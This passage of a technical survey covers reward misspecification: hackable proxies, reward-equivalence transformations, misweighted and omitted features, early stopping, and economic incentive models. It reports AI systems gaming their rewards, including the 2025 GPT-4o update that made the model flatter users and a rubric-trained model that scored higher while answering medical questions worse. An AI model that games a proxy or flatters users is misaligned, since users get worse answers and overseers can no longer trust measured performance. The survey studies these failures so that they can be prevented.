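Suppose the reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, which is worth 1.5 when the true reward is $[1,1,1]$. Under this policy, both $[1,1,0]$ and $[1,0,0]$ correlate positively with the true reward. Any optimal policy for $[1,1,0]$ cleans at least the attic and bedroom, which is worth 2 or more. This proxy is therefore safe by the looser definition, even though it is hackable over randomised policies. An optimal policy for $[1,0,0]$ may clean only the attic, which counts as hacking because it is worth 1, less than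 the reference policy. Liu and colleagues also use correlation, but they do not assume that any single proxy is reliable, so they train a policy against a set of proxies that correlate sufficiently with the true reward.

None of these definitions measures whether people end up worse off than they would be without the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference values for this. The *baseline value* is what people get if nobody deploys the system, and a result below it is detrimental. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, which is usually far lower. The further a result falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. By this standard, a robot that cleans only the attic is beneficial if the house would otherwise stay dirty, even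 though its proxy is hackable.

### The complete list of harmless differences

The only harmless non-trivial proxies over all stochastic policies are therefore those equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) identified exactly which rewards these are in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the current state, the action and the next state, and they assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. For a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three transformations turns one into the other.

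- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the change from dollars to cents.
- **Potential-based shaping** adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. The added terms cancel along a run, apart from a starting amount that no policy can affect. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.
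- **Redistribution over successor states** changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average the same for each state and action. Suppose a viewer who receives a certain recommendation stays with probability 0.8 and leaves otherwise. A reward of 10 for staying and 0 for leaving averages 8, so we can replace it with a flat reward of 8. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

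Each transformation clearly preserves the ranking. The theorem's main contribution is the converse, that if a proxy differs from the true reward in any other way, the two rewards rank some pair of policies differently.

More pairs of rewards would be harmless if training always found an optimal policy. For a robot that can clean every room without penalty, any proxy with three positive weights makes cleaning the whole house the best policy. But $[5,1,0.2]$ ranks most of the other policies differently from $[1,1,1]$, and this matters because reinforcement learning often stops at a suboptimal policy.

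Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem and use it to measure how far apart two rewards are. To compute their STARC ("standardised reward comparison") distance, they remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, scale both rewards to the same size, and measure the distance that remains. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. The worst possible loss of true value from optimising the wrong reward is proportional to this distance, up to constant factors.

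If the cleaning robot faces the same choice every day, we can calculate their standard version by hand. We scale each of the two lists of numbers to length 1, and the distance is half the length of the difference between the scaled lists.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable over deterministic policies? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | 0.30 |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | 0.46 |
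| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | 0.13 |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | 0.22 |

The proxy in the first row is unhackable over deterministic policies, yet it is further from its true reward than the hackable proxy in the last row. This is possible because hackability here depends on whether the proxy reverses the order of any two of the eight policies, while distance concerns how much true reward could be lost by optimizing the proxy over all policies.

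### What data can reveal about a reward

Designers often learn a reward from people's behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. Many different rewards can fit even unlimited data, a problem called *partial identifiability*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) sets out when this matters.

Their main tool is the *invariance partition*, which groups rewards that give the same result for a chosen calculation, such as finding the optimal policies or the behaviour of an expert who pursues the reward. When the result is the data we learn from, even unlimited data can identify only the true reward's group. When the result is what we need the reward for, any reward in the true reward's group is good enough. The data are therefore sufficient if every group for the data lies entirely inside one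 group for the use.

They worked out the groups for several kinds of data. The noisy expert in the table mostly takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are.

| Unlimited data | Changes in the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of an expert who uses all optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
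| The policy of a noisy expert | Potential-based shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least the changes hidden from noisy comparisons of whole runs, and positive scaling |

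Fragments reveal more than whole runs because they can start and end anywhere, so the shaping terms no longer add up to the same constant. This assumes that people judge a fragment only by the reward within it, not by what they expect to happen next.

Surprisingly, noisy comparisons also reveal more than noiseless ones. In the noise model used here, people make more mistakes when two returns are close. With the noise parameter set to 1, they choose the better option 73% of the time when its return is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. We can therefore infer the size of the difference from the error rate, while noiseless comparisons give only the order. If we know only that outcome C is better than B, and B better than A, we can't tell whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. A system has to make such comparisons whenever its actions have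 uncertain results.

In the second row of the table, a noisy expert's policy determines the reward except for shaping and redistribution. Both are on the list of harmless differences and preserve the ranking of all policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a system learning from such an expert is guaranteed to recover the true ranking if it has the right model of the expert's noise. Real people rarely fit these models exactly, so this result describes the best the method can achieve rather than how it performs in practice.

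Restricting the form of the reward can remove some of the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if a reward depends only on the state, a noisy expert's behaviour can identify it up to an added constant. This works only if, in the given environment, every shaping term with a non-constant potential would depend on the action and so break the restriction.

### When the environment changes

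The list of harmless differences holds only while the environment stays the same. In the redistribution example, the flat reward of 8 matched the reward of 10 for staying because viewers stayed 80% of the time. Suppose the system could also make a different recommendation that always earns 6. The original recommendation is better under both rewards, 8 to 6. If viewers become more impatient and stay only half the time, the original recommendation earns 5 on average under the first reward, so the system should switch. The flat reward would still be 8, so a system trained on it would not switch.

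Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that such failures can be arbitrarily bad. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a redistribution that was harmless in the old environment can produce any average rewards in the new one. Of the other two transformations, positive scaling is harmless in every environment, and shaping is harmless in any environment with the same discount factor.

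Reward learning can therefore look more reliable than it is. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many earlier methods ignored partial identifiability without harm, because every reward that fitted the data served their purpose equally well. The problem appeared in experiments when researchers tried to use a learned reward in a new environment.

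### Removing harmless differences before naming an error

The definitions of misweighting and ontological error compare the formulas of two rewards, but two different formulas can rank every policy identically.

A delivery robot's true reward is 10 for reaching its destination. A second reward also adds $d(s) - \gamma\,d(s')$ at each step, where $d$ is the remaining distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from 5 metres away to 4 adds 1.4, and moving back subtracts 0.5. This extra term is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -d$, so the two rewards rank all policies identically, even though the second looks like an ontological error because it contains a feature that the first lacks.

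The same example can be made to look like a misweighting. If one designer multiplies the distance term by 1 and another by 100, their rewards share the same features but weight them very differently. The ranking does not change, because any multiple of a potential is still a potential. A feature can also be left out without harm, as in the flat reward of 8 for a recommendation, which does not depend on whether the viewer stayed.

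A type of misspecification should therefore describe only the difference that remains after removing scaling, shaping and redistribution. If nothing remains, the proxy contains no error in that environment, even if its formula differs from the true reward's. In a simulation where researchers have written down both rewards, they can check this by standardising the two as the STARC distance does. The calculation can use estimated values, so it does not need an exact solution of the environment.

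Showing that an error is real takes much less work, because a single case where the two rewards rank policies in opposite order rules out all three harmless transformations. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the cars stopped on the ramp are enough to prove that these transformations can't account for the difference between average speed and commute time.

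## Misweighting: the right features with the wrong weights

A misweighted proxy uses the same features as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative weights. Let the true reward be $\theta^*\cdot\phi$ and the proxy be $\theta\cdot\phi$. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how a reward ranks policies, so the proxy is misweighted only if $\theta$ is not a positive multiple of $\theta^*$. The ratios between weights therefore matter. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, call $\theta_i/\theta_j$ the trade-off point between features $i$ and $j$. Signs matter too, because the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have the same ratio but rank policies in opposite orders.

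### Switching corners

We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected feature totals. An agent that randomises between two policies can reach any point on the line between them, so the attainable points form a convex region. With finitely many states and actions, this region has flat sides, and its corners come from deterministic policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows this for visit counts, and the same holds for feature totals because they are weighted sums of visit counts.

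With two features, policies of equal value lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. If we slide this line outwards, it last touches the region at a corner, or along a whole edge if there is a tie. Changing the ratio of the weights tilts the line, but the best policy stays the same until another corner has a higher value.

Suppose a driving agent chooses between three policies, and the reward features are speed and smoothness. The true weights are $(1,1)$ and the proxy's are $(1,w)$.

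| Policy | Speed, smoothness | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 10 | $10w$ |
| B | 7, 7 | 14 | $7+7w$ |
| C | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |

C overtakes B when $10 > 7+7w$, or $w < 3/7$ (about 0.43), and A overtakes B when $w > 7/3$. The designers could halve or double the weight on smoothness, and the agent's best choice would still be B. Just below 3/7, the true value drops from 14 to 10, and lowering the weight further, even to zero, doesn't reduce it any more. As with the cleaning robot, this tolerance applies only if training finds the best policy.

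Suppose a more capable agent also finds D, which is very fast and very rough, with totals of $(16,-8)$. At $w=0.5$, D scores 12 on the proxy against 10.5 for B, so the agent chooses D, whose true value is only 8. The same misweighting was harmless before the agent found D. D beats B whenever $w$ is below 0.6, so the lowest safe weight has risen from 0.43 to 0.6.

As long as B remains the best policy by the true reward, finding more policies can only narrow the range of safe weights, since each new one is another policy that B must outscore on the proxy. But a stronger agent may find a policy better than B. A policy with totals of $(12,5)$ would score 14.5 on the proxy at $w=0.5$, beating D, and its true value would be 17. More capability does not always make a misweighting worse, which fits the mixed results for Pan and colleagues' four misweighted proxies.

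### The angle between two rewards

The angle between the two weight vectors is one measure of how wrong the weights are, but it depends on the features' units. The angle between $(1,1)$ and $(1,0.5)$ is 18 degrees. If we measure smoothness in units a tenth as large, the same rewards have weights $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,0.05)$, and the angle shrinks to 3 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues instead treat each reward as a list with one number for each state-action pair. They remove the part that adds the same amount to the return under every policy, then measure the angle between what remains of the two rewards. This angle is a form of STARC distance.

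If the driving agent makes a single choice among A, B and C, the angle at $w=0.5$ is 55 degrees. Adding D as an option raises the angle to 92 degrees, so the proxy points slightly away from the true reward. Designers who did not know about D would think the proxy was much better than it is.

The same geometry explains why the true reward can rise before it falls. Suppose $w=0.4$, only A, B and C are available, and training follows the steepest increase in proxy reward.

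1. The agent starts by choosing each policy with probability one third, for a true value of 11.3. Away from the region's boundary, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy, and any angle below 90 degrees guarantees that the true value rises too.
2. The agent gives up A, the worst policy by the proxy. When the probability of A reaches zero, the agent chooses B 49% of the time and C 51%, and the true value has reached 12.0.
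3. It can now only shift between B and C. The proxy gives C a value of 10 and B a value of 9.8, so the agent moves towards C and the true value falls to 10.

Larger environments have many boundaries. Each one forces a change of direction, after which the true value may start to fall. Under steepest ascent, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next, which makes a fall more likely as training continues. A small angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a fall less likely.

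Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers are confident that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop at policy $\pi_i$ if the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert ,$$

where the last factor is the length of the proxy's list after the removal described above. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. Once it falls below the threshold, at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ would get worse.

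With $w=0.4$ and the exact angle for $\theta$, the rule stops training the driving agent once the agent has given up A, at a true value of 12.0, which prevents the fall to 10. With $w=0.5$, it stops at almost the same place, with a value of 12.1, although further training would have led to B and a value of 14. The rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops when the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the designers' bound on the angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

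Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward and made proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type of environment.

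Wider angles were associated with larger falls, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle alone accounted for about 8% of the variation. The proxies were blends of random rewards rather than designers' features with altered weights, so the 19.3% figure does not measure how often misweighting causes harm.

### Baker's model of distorted performance measures

Economists had already used an angle to describe the same problem in the workplace. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a model by the economist George Baker in which a worker divides effort between two tasks, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The employer cares about the worker's total contribution $y$ but can pay only for a performance measure $p$:

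$$y = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad p = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2 + \varphi .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ are noise. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of $b$ for each unit of $p$, and effort costs the worker $\tfrac12 a_1^2 + \tfrac12 a_2^2$. A worker who doesn't mind risk then chooses $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$, so the measure determines how the effort is divided and the bonus rate determines how much there is. The bonus rate that maximises total surplus, meaning contribution minus the cost of effort, is

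$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2} = \frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. The ratio of lengths corrects for the units of the measure, and the cosine captures how well it is aligned with the goal. From Gibbons's formulas, the surplus at this rate is $\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2\cos^2\theta$, so a distorted measure can deliver a share $\cos^2\theta$ of what a perfectly aligned one would.

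The table compares this share with the driving example. In both cases the goal has weights $(1,1)$ and the measure has weights $(1,w)$.

| $w$ | True value with A, B and C | True value with D as well | Share of surplus in Baker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 14 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 69% |

In the driving example, misweighting has no effect until the agent switches to another corner. In Baker's model, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so the worker responds to every change in the weights by dividing effort a little differently. The harm therefore grows gradually with the size of the error. An environment with very many policies may behave more like Baker's model, because its corners can lie close together.

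The employer can also weaken the incentive, which resembles early stopping. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the best bonus rate approaches zero. According to Gibbons, Baker used the model to show that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal and still be a poor basis for pay. A division's earnings and the firm's share price both move with the business cycle, so they may correlate for that reason alone. But paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect long-term work, which the share price also reflects.

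Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add career concerns to this model. Good test scores, for example, can make a teacher look talented and raise their later salary, so teachers have a reason to teach to the test even if the school pays no bonus for scores. They find that a distorted measure can be better than an aligned one. If career concerns already push a worker too far towards quality, a bonus that rewards only quantity can offset this. The best weights for one incentive therefore depend on the worker's other incentives.

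### Keeping trade-offs open

Designers may have two sources of evidence about the weights that contradict each other. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one. This suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has usually chosen cheap flights in the past, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The first pair of weights values an hour at \$9 and the second at about 11 cents. Each of the four available flights is the best choice somewhere in this range:

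| Value of an hour to Alice | Best flight |
|---|---|
| Under \$0.25 | \$1, 9 hours |
| \$0.25 to \$1.33 | \$2, 5 hours |
| \$1.33 to \$3 | \$6, 2 hours |
| Over \$3 | \$9, 1 hour |

If the assistant added the two rewards, it would value an hour at \$1 and book the \$2 flight without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that it should give some probability to every trade-off between the two extremes and check with Alice before booking. Two yes-or-no questions would be enough, since the assistant only needs to know which of the four ranges her value of an hour falls in. Her answers may not be enough if the options later change. A new flight costing \$4 and taking 3 hours would be best for anyone who values an hour at between \$1 and \$2, which overlaps two of the ranges.

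With more than two features, blending the weights from the two sources leaves out some trade-offs. Suppose the number of plane changes also matters, and the sources weight cost, hours and changes as $(-1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-9,-9)$. Every blend gives hours and changes equal weight, so no blend describes a traveller who hates long journeys but doesn't mind changing planes.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines two rewards by mixing the behaviour they produce instead of their weights. It simulates some choices under one reward and some under the other, then infers a single reward that would explain them all. Repeating this with different proportions produces a range of possible rewards. An agent that follows any of them, with the same small amount of randomness that the method assumes, gets average feature totals between those it would get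 under the two original rewards. Its true return is therefore never lower than it would be under the worse of the two.

But this guarantee excludes good compromises. For the \$1 and \$9 flights, dollars and hours add up to 10, so they add up to about 10 in any mixture of the two. For the two middle flights they add up to 7 and 8, so the agent would hardly ever book them. A variant called MIRD-IF allows intermediate trade-offs by also simulating choices under rewards that take each feature's weight from either source. However, it may leave the agent unsure what to do even when both original rewards lead to the same behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether allowing these trade-offs helps an agent that can ask questions.

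### Weighted rewards for language models

Developers of language models often combine several reward signals, and changing their relative weights can change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

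This is only partly a case of misweighting, because the ratings were a new signal and, as OpenAI notes, can themselves favour agreeable answers. The company also called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the weights.

Rubrics make the weights explicit. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good answer. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives cases in which they let several minor points of style outweigh factual correctness. Experts' weights can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged only about 0.2 and was negative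 in 10 rubrics.

Even an accurate ranking of criteria by importance does not determine their weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a criterion affects the comparison of two answers through its weight multiplied by the difference in their scores. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1, and two answers differ by 0.1 in accuracy and 0.8 in style, style decides the comparison because it contributes 0.8 and accuracy contributes 0.3. Setting weights requires knowing how much of one score is worth giving up for another, which a rating of importance does not provide. In the paper's tests, a benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings. Weights learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten, but they need extra data and tend to overfit.

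Developers can also adjust the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that doing so consistently beat fixed weights. The gains were limited for two models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers were always less accurate. Changing the weights can select a different policy from those attainable, but it cannot make answers both brief and accurate if no attainable policy produces such answers.

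In some cases the problem is using a weighted sum at all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics. The model's score on a health benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right.

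The researchers could see the cause in the reward before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Changing the weights did not prevent the decline. In any weighted sum with positive weights, enough minor points can make up for a missing essential one, and a heavier weight on the essential point only raises the number needed. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss.

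## Proxies that leave out something that matters

The simplest ontological error is an omission, where the true reward depends on a feature that the proxy ignores. A system trained on such a proxy gains nothing directly by damaging or protecting that feature, as with the cleaning robot and the kitchen. The omission becomes a problem when the feature takes up money, time or attention that the system could spend on something the proxy rewards.

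### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission is bound to do serious harm. Their model scores states of the world instead of policies:

1. A state is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. The true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute.
2. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the world is at this limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute $i$ also has a floor, $b_i$.
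3. The designers pick fewer than $L$ attributes and write a proxy utility that rises with each of these and ignores the rest.
4. The system moves the world through possible states until the proxy utility approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has none.

Suppose a planning system divides \$10 million between road repairs and flood defences. Each attribute is the base-10 logarithm of the millions of dollars spent on it, so each extra dollar brings less benefit than the last. The true utility is the sum of the two attributes, but the proxy counts only roads.

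| Roads, defences (\$ million) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 5, 5 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 9, 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9.999, 0.001 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The first shift of money helps because the roads were underfunded. The last two steps each lower the true utility by about 1 and raise the proxy by less than 0.005, but the system takes them.

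### The work each assumption does

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the system settles, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This result depends only on the shared constraint, and it doesn't necessarily mean that true utility falls. If the city's true utility were the total number of dollars spent, every division of the \$10 million would be equally good, so moving money out of flood defences would do no harm.

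The main theorem gives the extra condition that makes draining harmful. For every utility level $u$, the possible states with a true utility of at least $u$ must form a *compact* set, meaning one that includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The city meets this condition. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the true utility to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Otherwise, there is some incomplete proxy that the system can optimise fully without this happening.

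The proof that the condition is sufficient starts with the state that has the highest proxy utility among the possible states with a true utility of at least $u$. This state exists because the set is compact. If the floor allows it, the system can raise proxy utility further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute. Full optimisation will therefore reach a state with higher proxy utility, and every such state has a true utility below $u$.

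Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the true utility gained by spending one more unit of the shared resource on it. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually falls towards zero, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful. (Their proof also requires $U$ and $C$ to be sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resource cost of raising an attribute never to approach zero.)

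The floor determines how bad the outcome can get. If the law reserved \$1 million for flood defences, the city's true utility would never fall below 0.95. The loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts at $(1,1,7,7)$ and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. True utility can rise from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, where both omitted attributes are zero. It falls no further because negative values also use up resources under this constraint.

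### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute. If the designers also calculate the proxy as the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But it is hard for the system to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The rule also blocks useful trades. If \$8 million had to stay in flood defences, the city could never move to the better even split.

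The other remedy is to let people check the system at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful system could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacts. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces omitted attributes only to increase the ones in the proxy. They also assume that the utility and constraint functions are smooth, with $U$ concave and $C$ convex.

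Under these assumptions, people should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and revise the list as the world changes. Each round then raises the true utility, as long as the system changes the world only a little between updates and does not interfere with the updates. At the city's starting point, another dollar is worth four times as much on roads as on flood defences, so the proxy should include roads until spending on the two is equal.

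The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those inside it, which can happen too early. Suppose the city had three services with budgets of 2, 2 and 6, and the proxy could hold only one. The two poorest services would be equally sensitive, so the guarantee would end even though both would benefit from money taken from the third. Combining the remedies solves this. At each update, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all others fixed. Repeated trades between these attributes lead to the best possible state.

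Both remedies require designers to know how much every attribute currently matters when they choose the next proxy, including the attributes they leave out. The method therefore suits designers who can periodically judge the whole situation but can't write all of it into one reward.

### Omissions that do no harm

Economists had studied a similar problem among employees. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work with the basic result that agents shift effort towards measurable tasks. But the effect on unmeasured tasks depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two cases from this literature. Tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes that effort easier.

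Adding a term for this interaction to Baker's model of effort shows the difference. Suppose a worker earns 1 for each unit of effort $a_1$ and nothing for $a_2$, and effort costs $\tfrac12a_1^2+\tfrac12a_2^2+ka_1a_2$. If the tasks are independent ($k=0$), the worker chooses $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$. If they are complements, with $k=-0.5$, the worker puts 0.67 into the unpaid task because this makes the paid one easier. If they are substitutes, with $k=0.5$, the worker chooses $a_2=-0.67$, which means undoing useful work where that is possible.

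Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint excludes the first two cases, because in their model lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. Pan and colleagues' Riverraid proxy was closer to a complement, because flying further raised both rewards even though the proxy left out the game score.

Errors other than omission can also drain an attribute. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objected that the 2021 model covers only proxies that drop attributes, when a proxy can also include every attribute in a simplified way. To study such proxies, Cross and colleagues assume that the range of possible states is bounded and consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value any of these states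 at or below some level, then maximising some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead to a state they value at or below that level.

In the city example, optimising a proxy that gave flood defences a thousandth of the weight of roads would lead to spending about \$10,000 on them, for a true utility of −1. If the proxy gave them half the weight of roads, the true utility would be 1.35, close to the best possible 1.40. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, every proxy with an omission fails, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some complete proxies do, and do not address how likely training is to produce one that fails.

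### How often the assumptions hold

Goals often compete for a shared resource, since most use money, time or attention. Full optimisation of a fixed proxy is much rarer. YouTube, for example, changed its measure of success more than once, which was an informal way of updating the proxy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. It also says it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Its own argument for catastrophe applies to highly capable systems with a fixed objective, and the paper proves that limiting capability to the right degree yields valuable outcomes. In the city example, too, the best result comes at an intermediate stage of optimisation. None of this work measures how often real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

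### The missing political cost in the COVID simulator

The COVID simulator offers a test with a known omission. Its proxy counts infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly the rules change, but not political cost. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of training on this proxy, all of which start from a base policy that imitates sensible behaviour:

- **ORPO**, which Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed in 2024, penalises a policy for moving away from the base policy's visit counts.
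- **ORPO\*** is the same method with a better-trained estimate of how far the policy has moved.
- **Max-Min** trains against the worst reward that has a chosen correlation with the proxy under the base policy (0.7 here).
- **Linear Max-Min** considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the proxy's own features, with no negative weights.

The true reward is the proxy plus the political term, so the difference between them is each policy's political cost. The last two columns show each policy's value under the worst weights an adversary could choose, first for the proxy's features alone and then with political cost added. These columns use a separate scale, on which the base policy scores 0.

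| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Political cost | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, political cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 | 2.23 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO* | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | −5.93 | −9.90 | 3.97 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

For ORPO* and Max-Min, the adversary gave political cost a weight of zero because their policies never incurred any, so it could not be used against them. The weight does not reflect any assessment of politics by the two methods, which had no information about it. The base policy incurred no political cost either, and staying close to it probably kept theirs at zero. This constraint resembles the first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, and it works only if the base policy already does well on the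 feature the proxy omits.

Linear Max-Min was trained to do well under every allowed weighting of its features, but political cost was not one of them. Once the adversary could use political cost, it gave that feature the largest weight, and the policy's worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17. This was still the best worst case of the four trained policies. The policy also had the highest true reward, because its gains on the other features outweighed the political cost. But if the true reward gave political cost a weight of 16 instead of 10, this policy would be worse than the base policy.

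A method that can only reweight known features cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a missing feature. It can sometimes use a known feature as a partial substitute. For example, penalizing restrictions more heavily would reduce political backlash, but it would also discourage strict rules during a severe outbreak, when the public might accept them.

### Learning the missing part from preferences

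Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method that can add what the proxy lacks. Preference-Based Reward Repair keeps the designers' proxy and adds a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that scores each transition, so it isn't limited to the proxy's features. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, updates $g$ to fit the preferences, and repeats. For COVID, the reference policy imitates real-world restrictions.

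The method can account for a preference by raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the rejected one. It favours lowering, and it discourages corrections to runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both effects weaken over time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because many faulty proxies reward bad behaviour too generously. A proxy that leaves out a penalty always does this.

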